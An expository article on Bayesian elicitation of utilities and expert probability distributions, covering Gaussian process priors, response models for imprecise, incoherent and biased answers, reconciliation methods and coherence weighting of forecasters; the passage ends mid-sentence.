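# Inconsistent and Biased Answers in Bayesian Elicitation of Utilities and Expert Probability Distributions with Gaussian Processes

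## Elicited answers and Gaussian processes: the background

Elicitation means questioning a person to build a numerical model of what that person believes or prefers. Analysts use it where direct measurements are scarce. *Uncertain Judgements*, by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, gives the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks as cases where experts hold almost all the good information. The person who answers is called the respondent, or the expert when the questions concern probabilities. The analyst is the person or program that asks the questions and infers the model from the answers.

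Bayesian elicitation treats answers as imperfect measurements of a utility function or probability distribution that the analyst cannot observe. Many Bayesian methods use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, as the prior for this unknown function. How well these methods handle bad answers depends on the type of error.

### A patient's utilities and an engineer's forecast

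Suppose a patient with chronic pain must choose among treatments that would each leave a different level of pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The analyst wants the patient's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the patient prefers. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, write this as x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y), where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". They add that any increasing transformation of u represents the same preferences. A ranking therefore doesn't determine whether reducing pain from level 6 to level 5 is worth a dangerous operation.

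The standard gamble puts the numbers on a common scale. The respondent compares a sure outcome with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p, and states the p that makes the two equally good. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the sure outcome also has utility p. Suppose the patient finds ten years at pain level 3 as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of ten years in full health and a 0.3 chance of death within a week. The patient's utility for level 3 is then 0.7, provided that the patient ranks gambles by expected utility.

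In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) used gambles of this form to ask 302 members of the British public to value written descriptions of life with seizures caused by a brain tumour. The mean utility was 0.504 for one seizure a year with awareness intact, including its effects on daily life, and 0.337 for at least one seizure a week with impaired awareness. Taken at face value, the first figure means that respondents would on average accept about an even chance of death within a week to avoid ten years in that state, which is reason enough to ask what such answers measure.

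The other task is to elicit an expert's probability distribution, such as an engineer's distribution for the lifetime of a new pump bearing. The distribution's density is a curve, and the area under it between any two lifetimes is the probability that the true lifetime falls between them. A quantile is the lifetime that has a given probability below it. For the median, that probability is one half. Falconer, Frank and colleagues, in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe questions that fix a value and ask for a probability ("How likely is the bearing to fail within six years?") and questions that fix a probability and ask for a value ("Which lifetime is it equally likely to exceed or fall short of?"). If the engineer answers 0.3 to the first question and eight years to the second, infinitely many densities fit both answers.

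Bayes' theorem fills the gap with an explicit assumption. The prior is the probability the analyst gives to each possible utility function or density before the answers arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the actual answers under each one. The posterior, the analyst's updated probability, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Suppose the patient's utility for level 3 is either 0.6 or 0.8, with prior probability one half each. The analyst offers a gamble with a 0.7 chance of full health. A patient with utility 0.6 should take it and a patient with utility 0.8 should refuse, but the analyst assumes that either would answer correctly only nine times in ten. If the patient refuses, the posterior probability that the utility is 0.8 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

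The word "prior" has two uses in this literature. The engineer's distribution may serve as the prior in a later study of bearing failures, which is the sense used in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The analyst's prior describes what the engineer's distribution might look like.

### From two normal variables to a Gaussian process

An analyst can start building a prior over a whole function from two of its values, such as a patient's utilities u(3) and u(4) at neighbouring pain levels. The analyst gives the pair a bivariate normal distribution in which each utility has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and so variance 0.04. The analyst also assumes a correlation of 0.8, because somebody who can tolerate level 3 can probably tolerate level 4. The covariance is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032.

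Now the analyst learns u(3). The distribution of u(4) is still normal, and Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, give the general formulas for its mean and variance. For two variables they reduce to

$$\text{mean} = m_4 + \frac{k_{43}}{k_{33}}\,\bigl(u(3) - m_3\bigr), \qquad \text{variance} = k_{44} - \frac{k_{43}^2}{k_{33}},$$

where m stands for a prior mean and k for a variance or covariance. If u(3) is exactly 0.7, the mean of u(4) rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.66, and its variance falls to 0.04 − 0.0256 = 0.0144, a standard deviation of 0.12. One answer about level 3 has told the analyst a good deal about level 4.

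Answers are rarely exact, so let the patient's stated value equal u(3) plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. In the formulas, the stated value replaces u(3), and the noise variance, 0.01, is added to k₃₃ in the denominators. If the patient states 0.7, u(4) has a posterior mean of 0.628 and a standard deviation of 0.140. The posterior mean of u(3) is 0.66 rather than 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.089, because the method treats part of the difference between the stated value and the prior mean as error.

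The observed value appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, as Do and colleagues remark of the general case. With a fixed noise variance, contradictory answers therefore produce no more uncertainty than consistent ones. Suppose the analyst asks about level 3 twice. If the patient says 0.6 both times, the posterior has mean 0.589 and standard deviation 0.067. If the patient says 0.9 and then 0.3, the posterior is identical, because the two answers have the same average. Disagreement can affect the uncertainty only if the analyst also estimates the noise variance from the answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the common way to do this, which is to choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the answers averaged over all the functions in the prior.

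Nothing in this limits the analyst to two pain levels. Eleven levels need eleven means and an 11 × 11 table of covariances. A Gaussian process goes further and supplies a mean for every point and a covariance for every pair of points, so that the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The function that gives the covariances is the kernel. A common choice, the squared exponential, is

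$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly correlation falls with distance. A length-scale of 1.5 pain levels gives the example's correlation of 0.80 between neighbouring levels, 0.41 between levels two apart and almost none between levels five apart. With ℓ = 3, the exact answer of 0.7 at level 3 would give u(4) a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.065. With ℓ = 0.5, the mean would be 0.53 and the standard deviation 0.198, barely lower than before the answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows the same effect in plots, where short length-scales give wigglier functions and uncertainty that grows quickly away from the data.

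The variance σ² sets how far the function tends to stray from its mean, but not how quickly it varies. Its size relative to the noise variance determines how much weight an answer gets. With a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate at level 3 moves 80 per cent of the way from the prior mean to the answer when σ² = 0.04, and 94 per cent when σ² = 0.16.

These settings are assumptions about the respondent, and they determine which answers look suspicious. Suppose the patient gives exactly 0.7 for level 3 and then 0.3 for level 4. The two answers are logically consistent, but under the length-scale of 1.5, the second is three standard deviations below its expected value. Under a length-scale of 0.5, it is little more than one below. An analyst who chooses a smooth kernel will therefore treat the second answer as an error, while another would treat it as a sharp change in the patient's preferences.

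A plain Gaussian process also leaves out some things the analyst knows. In the example, a given utility has about a 1 per cent chance of lying outside the range from 0 to 1, and utility can rise with pain. A density must be non-negative and integrate to 1, but the definition of a Gaussian process ensures neither.

### Imprecision, inconsistency and bias

The engineer says the bearing has a 0.3 probability of failing within six years. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, her belief could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35. This is imprecision, the inability to state a value exactly, either because the expert rounds or because the belief itself is vague. The format of a question can also cause imprecision. Robinson and colleagues recorded answers on a list of probabilities in steps of 10 per cent, so each answer could place a utility only to within a step.

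Next the analyst asks her for the probabilities that the bearing fails in its first five years, in its next five, or later. She answers 0.25, 0.45 and 0.25. Exactly one of the three events must happen, so their probabilities must sum to 1, but hers sum to 0.95. Her answers are inconsistent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all. Inconsistency among probability judgements is called incoherence, and one family of methods treats the incoherent numbers as noisy measurements of coherent ones. Here the cause may just be rounding. If her beliefs are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, which sum to 1, rounding each to the nearest 0.05 gives exactly her answers.

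Then the analyst asks about twenty different components, and for each the engineer gives an interval that she is 90 per cent sure contains the lifetime. Years later, only twelve of the twenty lifetimes have fallen inside their intervals. Her intervals were too narrow, and if she does the same with every component, this is bias, which is error that shifts answers in a predictable direction and does not average out. She also lacks calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur. No interval contradicted any other, so the analyst could not have found the problem by studying her answers alone.

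Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, use the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, to show that coherent probabilities can still conflict with a person's other beliefs. Suppose a person gives heads and tails equal chances on the first toss, and a probability of 0.6 that the second toss differs from the first. Then two heads have probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as do two tails, and each mixed sequence has probability 0.3. The four sum to 1 and obey every law of probability, though for a fair coin each should be 0.25. Tversky and Kahneman argue that such judgements contradict the person's own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. They want judged probabilities to fit everything a person believes, but concede that no simple formal procedure can test for that.

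The same paper describes three heuristics that produce bias of this kind. The first is availability, where people judge how likely an event is by how easily instances come to mind. An engineer who replaced a failed bearing last week may expect the next one to fail sooner. The second is representativeness, where people judge by resemblance and neglect how common things are. Subjects who read a personality sketch gave essentially the same probability that it described an engineer whether the group it came from held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. The third is anchoring, where people start from a number at hand and adjust too little. In one experiment, a wheel of fortune gave some subjects a starting value of 10 per cent and others 65 per cent, and their median estimates of the African share of United Nations membership were 25 and 45 per cent. Paying subjects for accuracy did not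 reduce the effect. According to O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, anchoring on a best guess may partly explain overconfidence, the habit of giving intervals narrower than one's knowledge warrants.

O'Hagan's classroom experiment shows how a single anchor can shift several answers at once. Participants judged the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. The order of the questions was random. Roughly 90 people answered in each order, and those who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. The participants were attending training courses and were not a random sample, but the pattern recurred in nearly all of the ten courses. Raising both probabilities does not violate the laws of probability, as long as the one for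 2 million stays at least as high as the one for 8 million.

Bias in one answer can also carry over to others through the calculation of utilities. A gamble on immediate death makes little sense for short-lived seizures, so Robinson and colleagues used an intermediate state of poor health as the bad outcome and valued that state separately. If its utility is A, a seizure with indifference probability p has utility p + (1 − p)A. A respondent who overrates the intermediate state by 0.1 overrates every seizure by 0.1 × (1 − p), but the ranking of the seizures stays the same. The software also blocked respondents from switching back and forth within a list of gambles, so orderly answers within a list are no evidence of accuracy.

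Bias sometimes shows up as inconsistency, when different questions bias the answers in different directions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the 10th or 90th percentiles of 24 quantities, then showed the group's median answers to other people and asked for the odds that each true value lay above or below them. Consistent judgements would have given odds of 9 to 1, but the median reply was 3 to 1. Compared with the true values, the first group's distributions were too narrow and the second group's too wide, which fits the idea that the first group anchored on a best guess and the second on even odds. An analyst who used only one of the two question formats would not have seen this inconsistency.

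### The response model

An analyst can deal with flawed answers without a theory of how they arise. Mikkola and colleagues describe the dominant practice as choosing a convenient family of distributions and fitting it to the answers, usually by least squares. They recommend asking for more judgements than the fit needs. Two quantiles determine a normal distribution exactly, for example, so it takes a third quantile to check whether the answers are consistent with one.

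The Bayesian alternative needs a response model, which is the assumed probability of each possible answer given the respondent's underlying utility or belief. Mikkola and colleagues write it as p(z | q, θ), where z is the answer, q is the question and θ is the respondent's belief. It is the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, and the nine-times-in-ten rule for the pain patient was a small example. Under that rule, if the patient refuses a gamble and later accepts the same one, the two answers cancel and the posterior goes back to one half. If the model allowed no errors, those answers would have probability zero under every utility function, and the posterior would be undefined.

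The Gaussian process describes the function in the respondent's head, and the response model has to account for any difference between that function and the spoken answer. Benavoli and Azzimonti build their tutorial on this division, using the same kind of prior throughout and a different likelihood for each departure from perfect rationality. For rounding to tenths, the likelihood maps any belief between 0.25 and 0.35 to the answer 0.3. For random slips, it includes a noise term. A bias needs its own term, which is harder to handle mathematically.

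Suppose every stated utility for pain level 3 equals u + b + ε, where ε is fresh noise in each answer and b is a bias common to all of them. If the response model omits b, a hundred answers with noise of standard deviation 0.1 shrink the posterior standard deviation of u to 0.01. If b is actually 0.1, the estimate is wrong by ten times its stated uncertainty. If the analyst instead includes b, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, more answers give a more precise estimate of u + b but cannot separate u from b. The standard deviation of u then cannot fall below 0.089 with any number of answers, the same value that a single noisy but unbiased answer gave earlier. To reduce it further, the analyst has to learn more about b from another source or make a stronger assumption about it.

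## Reconciling probability judgements that contradict one another

The engineer whose three probabilities for the pump bearing summed to 0.95 has to change at least one of them, but the laws of probability don't determine which. She could add the missing 0.05 to one number, spread it over all three, or start again. Leonard Savage noted this problem in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. He observed that people give up opinions they feel unsure of before those they feel sure of, and complained that he had no precise way to express the difference.

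Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, proposed treating the expert as a measuring instrument. A surveyor's measured angles and distances rarely fit the laws of plane geometry exactly, so the surveyor looks for true positions that could have produced them. Lindley and colleagues do the same with stated probabilities, using the laws of probability in place of geometry.

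### The expert as a measuring instrument

The model assumes that the expert has a coherent probability π for an event A, such as rain tomorrow, which the analyst cannot see. The expert states a number q, which may differ from π because people find it hard to put their uncertainty into figures. With several events, π and q are lists of numbers, and only π has to obey the laws of probability.

The analyst, whom Lindley and colleagues assume to be coherent, needs three distributions. The prior p(A) is the analyst's own probability of rain. The distribution p(π | A) describes how well informed the expert is, by giving the coherent probabilities π the analyst would expect from the expert if it is going to rain and if it is going to stay dry. The response model p(q | π) describes the errors the expert makes in stating π. Lindley and colleagues also assume that q provides no information about the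 weather beyond π.

An analyst can use these distributions in two ways. In the internal approach, the analyst wants to know what the expert really thinks, and infers π:

$$p(\pi\mid q)\propto p(q\mid \pi)\,p(\pi), \qquad p(\pi)=\sum_A p(\pi\mid A)\,p(A).$$

In the external approach, the analyst wants to know whether it will rain, and treats the expert's answer as evidence:

$$p(A\mid q)\propto p(q\mid A)\,p(A), \qquad p(q\mid A)=\int p(q\mid\pi)\,p(\pi\mid A)\,d\pi.$$

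Lindley and colleagues work an example in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of one half and have no upper or lower limit, so a normal distribution suits them. The analyst thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. The forecaster's coherent log-odds have mean 1 before a wet day and −1 before a dry one, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in stating them has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.82, the internal approach estimates the forecaster's coherent probability at 0.80, since a little of the stated figure is probably error. The external approach gives the analyst a probability of 0.92 for rain. The analyst is more confident than the forecaster because such a high figure is much more common before wet days than before dry ones. In the extreme case, if a forecaster always says 0.6 before rain and 0.4 before dry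 weather, an analyst who hears 0.6 can be certain of rain.

The two approaches agree when p(A | π) = π, which means that the analyst would adopt the expert's coherent probability on learning it. This requires the expert to be calibrated, and the forecaster in the example is not, because when this forecaster's coherent probability is 0.73, the analyst's should be 0.88. The internal approach corrects only the errors that arise between π and q, so it does not remove overconfidence from an expert who is already coherent. To remove it, the analyst has to know p(q | A), for instance from a record of the expert's past forecasts and their outcomes.

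The external approach has its own difficulty, which Simon French raised with Lindley and colleagues. If the analyst and the forecaster have studied the same weather charts, the analyst should expect the forecaster to agree with him whether or not it rains. Their agreement is then weak evidence, and an analyst who overlooks this counts the information in the charts twice.

### Least squares

The internal approach becomes simple under two assumptions: the errors in q are independent and normal with the same variance σ², and the prior for π is flat over all coherent values. The posterior density is then

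$$p(\pi\mid q)\propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (q_i-\pi_i)^2\Bigr)$$

for coherent π, and zero for any other. It is highest where the sum of squares is smallest, so the most probable coherent probabilities are those nearest to the stated ones.

Take n events of which exactly one must happen. The analyst minimises the sum of squares subject to Σπᵢ = 1. At the minimum, every difference πᵢ − qᵢ has the same value, because otherwise the analyst could lower the sum by moving a little probability from an event with a larger difference to one with a smaller. The n equal differences must add up to the shortfall, so

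$$\hat\pi_i = q_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1-\sum_j q_j\Bigr).$$

Lindley and colleagues asked a man for the probabilities that he would die of various causes. His five answers summed to 0.83, which they suggest may be because the topic was unpleasant. The rule adds 0.17/5 = 0.034 to each answer to bring the total to 1.

| Cause of death | Stated | Equal errors in probability | Equal errors in log-odds | Heart disease least certain |
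|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Heart disease | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.318 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Other natural causes | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.213 |
| Accident, suicide and the like | 0.08 | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.093 |

Adding 0.034 to every probability raises the smallest by more than 40 per cent and the largest by 14 per cent. That is hard to defend if people state small probabilities with smaller errors. If errors are equal in size on the log-odds scale, errors in probability are roughly proportional to q(1 − q), and the adjustments are then proportional to q²(1 − q)². This adds 0.06 of the missing 0.17 to the probability of cancer and only 0.01 to that of violent death.

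The analyst can also ask how sure the respondent is of each number, which makes Savage's distinction precise. Lindley and colleagues had their subject give a range for every probability and took the widths as proportional to the standard deviations of the errors. Each answer is then adjusted by a share of the shortfall proportional to its variance. The last column of the table shows the result if the range for heart disease is three times as wide as the others. Its variance is then nine times as large, so it receives nine thirteenths of the adjustment.

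Products of probabilities need a little more work. In another of their examples, a meteorologist gives a probability of 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both. The first two numbers imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the third. Let the coherent values be a, b and ab. With equal weights, the analyst minimises

$$(0.4-a)^2+(0.8-b)^2+(0.2-ab)^2.$$

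Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = (0.4 + 0.2b)/(1 + b²) and b = (0.8 + 0.2a)/(1 + a²). Solving the two equations in turn until the values settle gives a = 0.35, b = 0.78 and ab = 0.27. The first-day probability, a, moves about twice as far as the conditional probability, b, because a small change in a alters the product about twice as much as the same change in b. Assuming equal errors in log-odds instead gives a = 0.33, b = 0.78 and ab = 0.26.

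The answer thus depends on how the analyst measures distance. Many measures other than squared distance are not symmetric, so *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes two versions of each repair, one minimising the distance from the coherent probabilities to the stated ones and the other minimising the distance in the opposite direction. The analyst also need not use the normal distribution. Lindley returned to the problem in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), where several people each give a mean and a standard deviation for the same quantity, and argued for t-distributions instead. These allow for occasional large errors, so an opinion far from all the others loses influence.

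### Several routes to one probability

Making the estimates coherent improves their precision only slightly in the causes-of-death example. With n events, the variance of each estimate falls from σ² to (1 − 1/n)σ², a reduction of a fifth when n = 5. Lindley and colleagues point out that asking the same question again does not give an independent measurement, because people remember their earlier answers. They suggest reaching the same probability by a different route, which they call extending the conversation.

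In one example, a respondent judges the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years. The respondent gives 0.7 directly, but also gives 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they do not. Everyone accepts that the new methods have a one-half chance of appearing, so the indirect answer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the respondent's three probabilities have independent errors with variance σ², the direct answer has variance σ² and the indirect one has variance (0.25 + 0.25)σ² = 0.5σ². Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add, so the combined estimate has 1 + 2 = 3 times the precision of the direct answer alone. Weighting each answer by its precision gives a combined estimate of (0.7 + 2 × 0.65)/3 = 0.67. If the probability of the solar breakthrough is also a judgement with the same error,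 the combined estimate still has 2.7 times the precision of the direct answer.

The errors may well not be independent, however, because a respondent who worries too much about oil supplies will probably overstate all three probabilities of a crisis. Lindley and colleagues repeat the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors. The estimate is still 0.67, but its precision is now only 50 per cent higher than that of the direct answer. A correlation of 0.5 arises when half of each error's variance comes from a component common to all the answers. Combining the three answers cuts the separate half to a third and leaves the common half unchanged, so the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 times σ². The common component behaves like the shared bias b in the patient's utilities, so further questions of the same kind could not bring the variance below 0.5σ². The analyst also could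 not detect the correlation from the size of the disagreement here, because 0.65 and 0.7 are close under either assumption.

Lindley and colleagues doubt that people can state such correlations, though they think people might be able to give upper and lower limits. The correlation did not affect the estimate in this example, and in their experience it usually has little effect. An analyst who ignores it will therefore often report a reasonable estimate with far too much confidence.

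### Sure losses and linear programming

Another approach uses bets instead of a model of errors. Suppose the meteorologist will buy or sell, at the stated probabilities, tickets that pay 1 if an event happens. A bettor buys one ticket on rain on both days for 0.2, sells 0.8 of a ticket on rain on the first day for 0.32, and sells one ticket on rain on the second day for 0.8, with the price refunded if the first day is dry. These trades bring in 0.92. If both days are wet, the bettor then collects 1 and pays out 1.8. If only the first is wet, the bettor pays out 0.8, and if the first is dry, the bettor refunds 0.8. The bettor therefore ends up 0.12 ahead in every case, which is the gap between 0.32 and 0.2. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sure win is possible if and only if the stated probabilities are incoherent.

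Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, turned this into a method of reconciliation. The unknowns are the probabilities of the elementary outcomes, here the four combinations of wet and dry days. Every judgement, even a conditional one, becomes a linear equation in these probabilities. For example, "0.8 if the first day is wet" becomes P(both) − 0.8 × P(first) = 0. When no distribution satisfies all the equations, the analyst looks for one that minimises the largest violation. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Least squares with conditional probabilities, by contrast, can have several local minima, which makes the best answer harder to find.

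For the rain judgements, the smallest achievable maximum violation is 0.043. This equals the bettor's profit per ticket (0.12 on 2.8 tickets), because the bettor's search for the best bet and the analyst's search for the nearest distribution are two forms of the same linear program. The reconciled values are 0.36, 0.68 and 0.24. The conditional probability falls much further than under least squares because it is multiplied by P(first) in its equation, so a given error in it produces a smaller violation. The analyst can offset this with weights. When exactly one of the events must happen, Nau's method and least squares give the same answer.

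Nau also applied the method to seven judgements that one of Lindley, Tversky and Brown had made about the cause of another's death. The first four were probabilities of 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for other diseases and 0.12 for unnatural causes. The other three were the probabilities of heart failure, cancer and other diseases given a natural death, which were 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. These judgements are inconsistent because the first four sum to 0.95 rather than 1, and the ratio of heart failure to cancer, which should be the same in both sets, is 1.22 in the first and 1.32 in the second. The linear program revised the first four to 0.343, 0.282, 0.243 and 0.133, and the conditional probabilities to 0.395, 0.325 and 0.280.

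The same method accepts intervals. The expert gives a lower probability, which is the highest price at which she would buy a ticket, and an upper probability, which is the lowest price at which she would sell one. The judgements are coherent if at least one distribution fits inside all the intervals. Suppose the engineer puts the probability that a bearing fails within six years between 0.2 and 0.4, and the probability that it lasts longer between 0.65 and 0.75. The second interval implies a probability of failure between 0.25 and 0.35, so the analyst can narrow the first to that range. Nau considered buying and selling prices easier to interpret than the variances of errors in one's own probabilities. However, an interval doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible.

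### Effects on accuracy

Replacing incoherent unconditional probabilities with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, always makes them more accurate. Accuracy here is judged by the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The coherent sets form a convex region, which always contains the actual outcomes because a list of outcomes is itself a coherent set of probabilities. Moving from a point outside a convex region to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point in the region, including the actual outcomes. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite this result for all linear constraints.

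The guaranteed gain can be very small. In the causes-of-death example, it is 5 × 0.034² = 0.006 whichever cause proves right. If the man dies of cancer, the total squared error falls from 0.659 to 0.653, but the errors on the other four causes all grow, because the guarantee covers only the total. The guarantee fails for conditional probabilities, whose coherent values do not form a convex region. If rain falls on the first day only, reconciliation raises the meteorologist's total squared error from 1.04 to 1.10.

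*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to repair contradictory forecasts by GPT-5.1, a language model with access to news searches. The 1,587 test questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. For each question, the researchers generated related ones, such as its negation, and had the model forecast each separately. They measured accuracy on the original questions by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8 per cent. Averaging ten runs on the same question improved it by 6.6 per cent but left many contradictions.

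The largest gain, 9.3 per cent, came from a second model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the gain was 2.7 per cent, about the same as from using the nearest coherent set. The reasoning therefore contained information about which forecast to trust that the probabilities did not. An untrained language model also made the forecasts fully coherent, but worsened the Brier score by 4.0 per cent.

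When there are many judges, the analyst can also use incoherence to decide how much weight to give each one. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* shows with a small example that one judge who thinks two events together are more likely than one of them alone can make a plain average incoherent too. Coherence weighting first adjusts each judge's answers to the nearest coherent set and records the distance moved, ι. It then averages the adjusted answers with weights that fall as ι grows, such as exp(−βι). With β = 10, a judge with ι = 0.1 gets 37 per cent of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

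Karvetski and colleagues tried this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) and reported improvements of up to 30 per cent over a simple average. Their 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to isolate the effect of the weights. They first made the answers coherent, then compared weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting cut the mean absolute error by up to 21.4 per cent. In a second data set, 2,858 people used statistics they were given to estimate probabilities about two fictional species of turtle, and weighting cut the error by up to 38.0 per cent. Both figures are the best of many combinations of weighting rule, strength and group size, so an analyst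 who must choose a rule in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

Collins and colleagues explain the two successes differently. The turtle problems required Bayes' theorem, so a person who reasoned coherently from the statistics also got the right answer. In the general-knowledge task, coherence was a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will answer 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for either, without thinking about the laws of probability. The weights worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, because respondents who didn't know the facts then found it harder to stay coherent by remembering their earlier answers.

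The method fails when people are coherent for reasons other than knowledge. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything, which is coherent but uninformative. Under the strongest weighting in one condition, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four and give that person a large weight. A judge who is certain of a falsehood can also be perfectly coherent. Coherence on other topics was a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on the topic at hand, and weights based on it brought almost no improvement in the version of the general-knowledge task that kept related statements together.

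*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from about 16,000 judges, and found that weighting the judges by credibility improved on coherent adjustment alone. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compared 15 language models on forecasts of stock returns, measuring incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. However, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence can therefore help to rank forecasters, but it is a poor measure of how much better one is than another.

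### Whether there is a true probability to recover

The internal approach assumes that the expert has a coherent π before the analyst asks. Robert Winkler had rejected this assumption in 1967. In his view, a person has no true distribution for the analyst to discover, only one that the person is content with for now.

Brown and Lindley (1978) ask in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* whether a person's knowledge at a given moment determines a single right answer. They describe an American defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the size of the Soviet army by the fraction stationed there, update an older count, or scale up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. The methods gave him different distributions, with different consequences for defence policy. He may have had a true distribution all along, in which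 case at least two of the methods distorted it. Or, if Winkler is right, each method led him to form an opinion he did not have before. The order effect in O'Hagan's census experiment can be read in the same two ways.

The choice between them matters more for some methods than for others. Without a true π, the response model p(q | π) describes errors around a quantity that does not exist, so a threefold gain in precision is meaningless. The external approach can still work, because the analyst can assess p(q | A) directly and check it against what happens. The guarantee about squared errors does not need a true π either, because it compares the judgements only with outcomes. An analyst therefore needs to settle the choice only when the aim is to report what the expert believes, rather than to forecast well.

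Lindley and colleagues offer a partial solution by linking the precision of a judgement to its stability under further thought. Most people would stay close to one half for a tossed coin, but might change their minds several times about a tossed thumbtack. Brown and Lindley develop this idea into an alternative to Bayesian updating, in which the analyst adjusts the least stable judgements most, to change the person's settled opinions as little as possible. Here π is the opinion a person would reach on reflection, which is close to Winkler's position. But they admit that the rationale is incomplete, and people who reflect in different ways may settle on different probabilities.

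Lindley and colleagues also consider the objection that, if people are incoherent, there is no reason to assume that the analyst's three distributions are coherent. Reconciling those would take further distributions, and so on without end. They reply that the process has to stop somewhere, and that a person with time, pencil and paper can be more coherent than the same person answering quickly. Nau concludes more cautiously that if an expert needs help to become coherent, her probabilities are not fully defined until someone specifies the procedure for reconciling them. He would ask how firmly she holds her judgements even if they are coherent from the start, since that may be luck.

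The analyst can show the reconciled numbers to the expert and ask whether she accepts them. Novick and Lindley did this with utilities, fitting one curve to two utility curves that a person had given by different methods and then letting the person revise it. This suits Winkler's view, since the test is whether the person is content with the result. But the expert may anchor on the analyst's figure, accepting it mainly because she has just seen it.

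## Modelling an expert's probability density with a Gaussian process

Reconciliation gives the analyst a few coherent probabilities, but many uses of an expert's opinion need a whole density. Analysts usually fit a distribution from a convenient family, such as the gamma. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, object that this forces the expert's beliefs into the chosen family and ignores the other distributions that fit the answers equally well.

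This approach treats the expert's density as the unknown in Bayes' theorem. Let θ be the lifetime of the pump bearing and f(θ) the engineer's density for it. The posterior mean of f is the best estimate of her density, and the spread around it measures how much uncertainty about her density remains after she has answered. As in the internal approach of Lindley and colleagues, the aim is to report what the expert believes, including any overconfidence, and not to estimate how long bearings really last.

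Some statisticians would still report a single density. E. T. Jaynes favoured the one with the greatest entropy, which adds as little information as possible to the expert's answers. If the expert gives a few quantiles and firm upper and lower limits, that density is constant between neighbouring quantiles and can change abruptly at each one. Colman (2024), in *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, doubts that experts would accept its sudden drops as their own opinion. Colman also argues that using only one of the possible densities introduces a bias of unknown size and direction into any later estimate of uncertainty.

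### The prior over densities

Oakley and O'Hagan give f a Gaussian process prior. Its mean is a member g(θ) of a standard family, in their main case a normal density with mean m and variance v. Its covariance is

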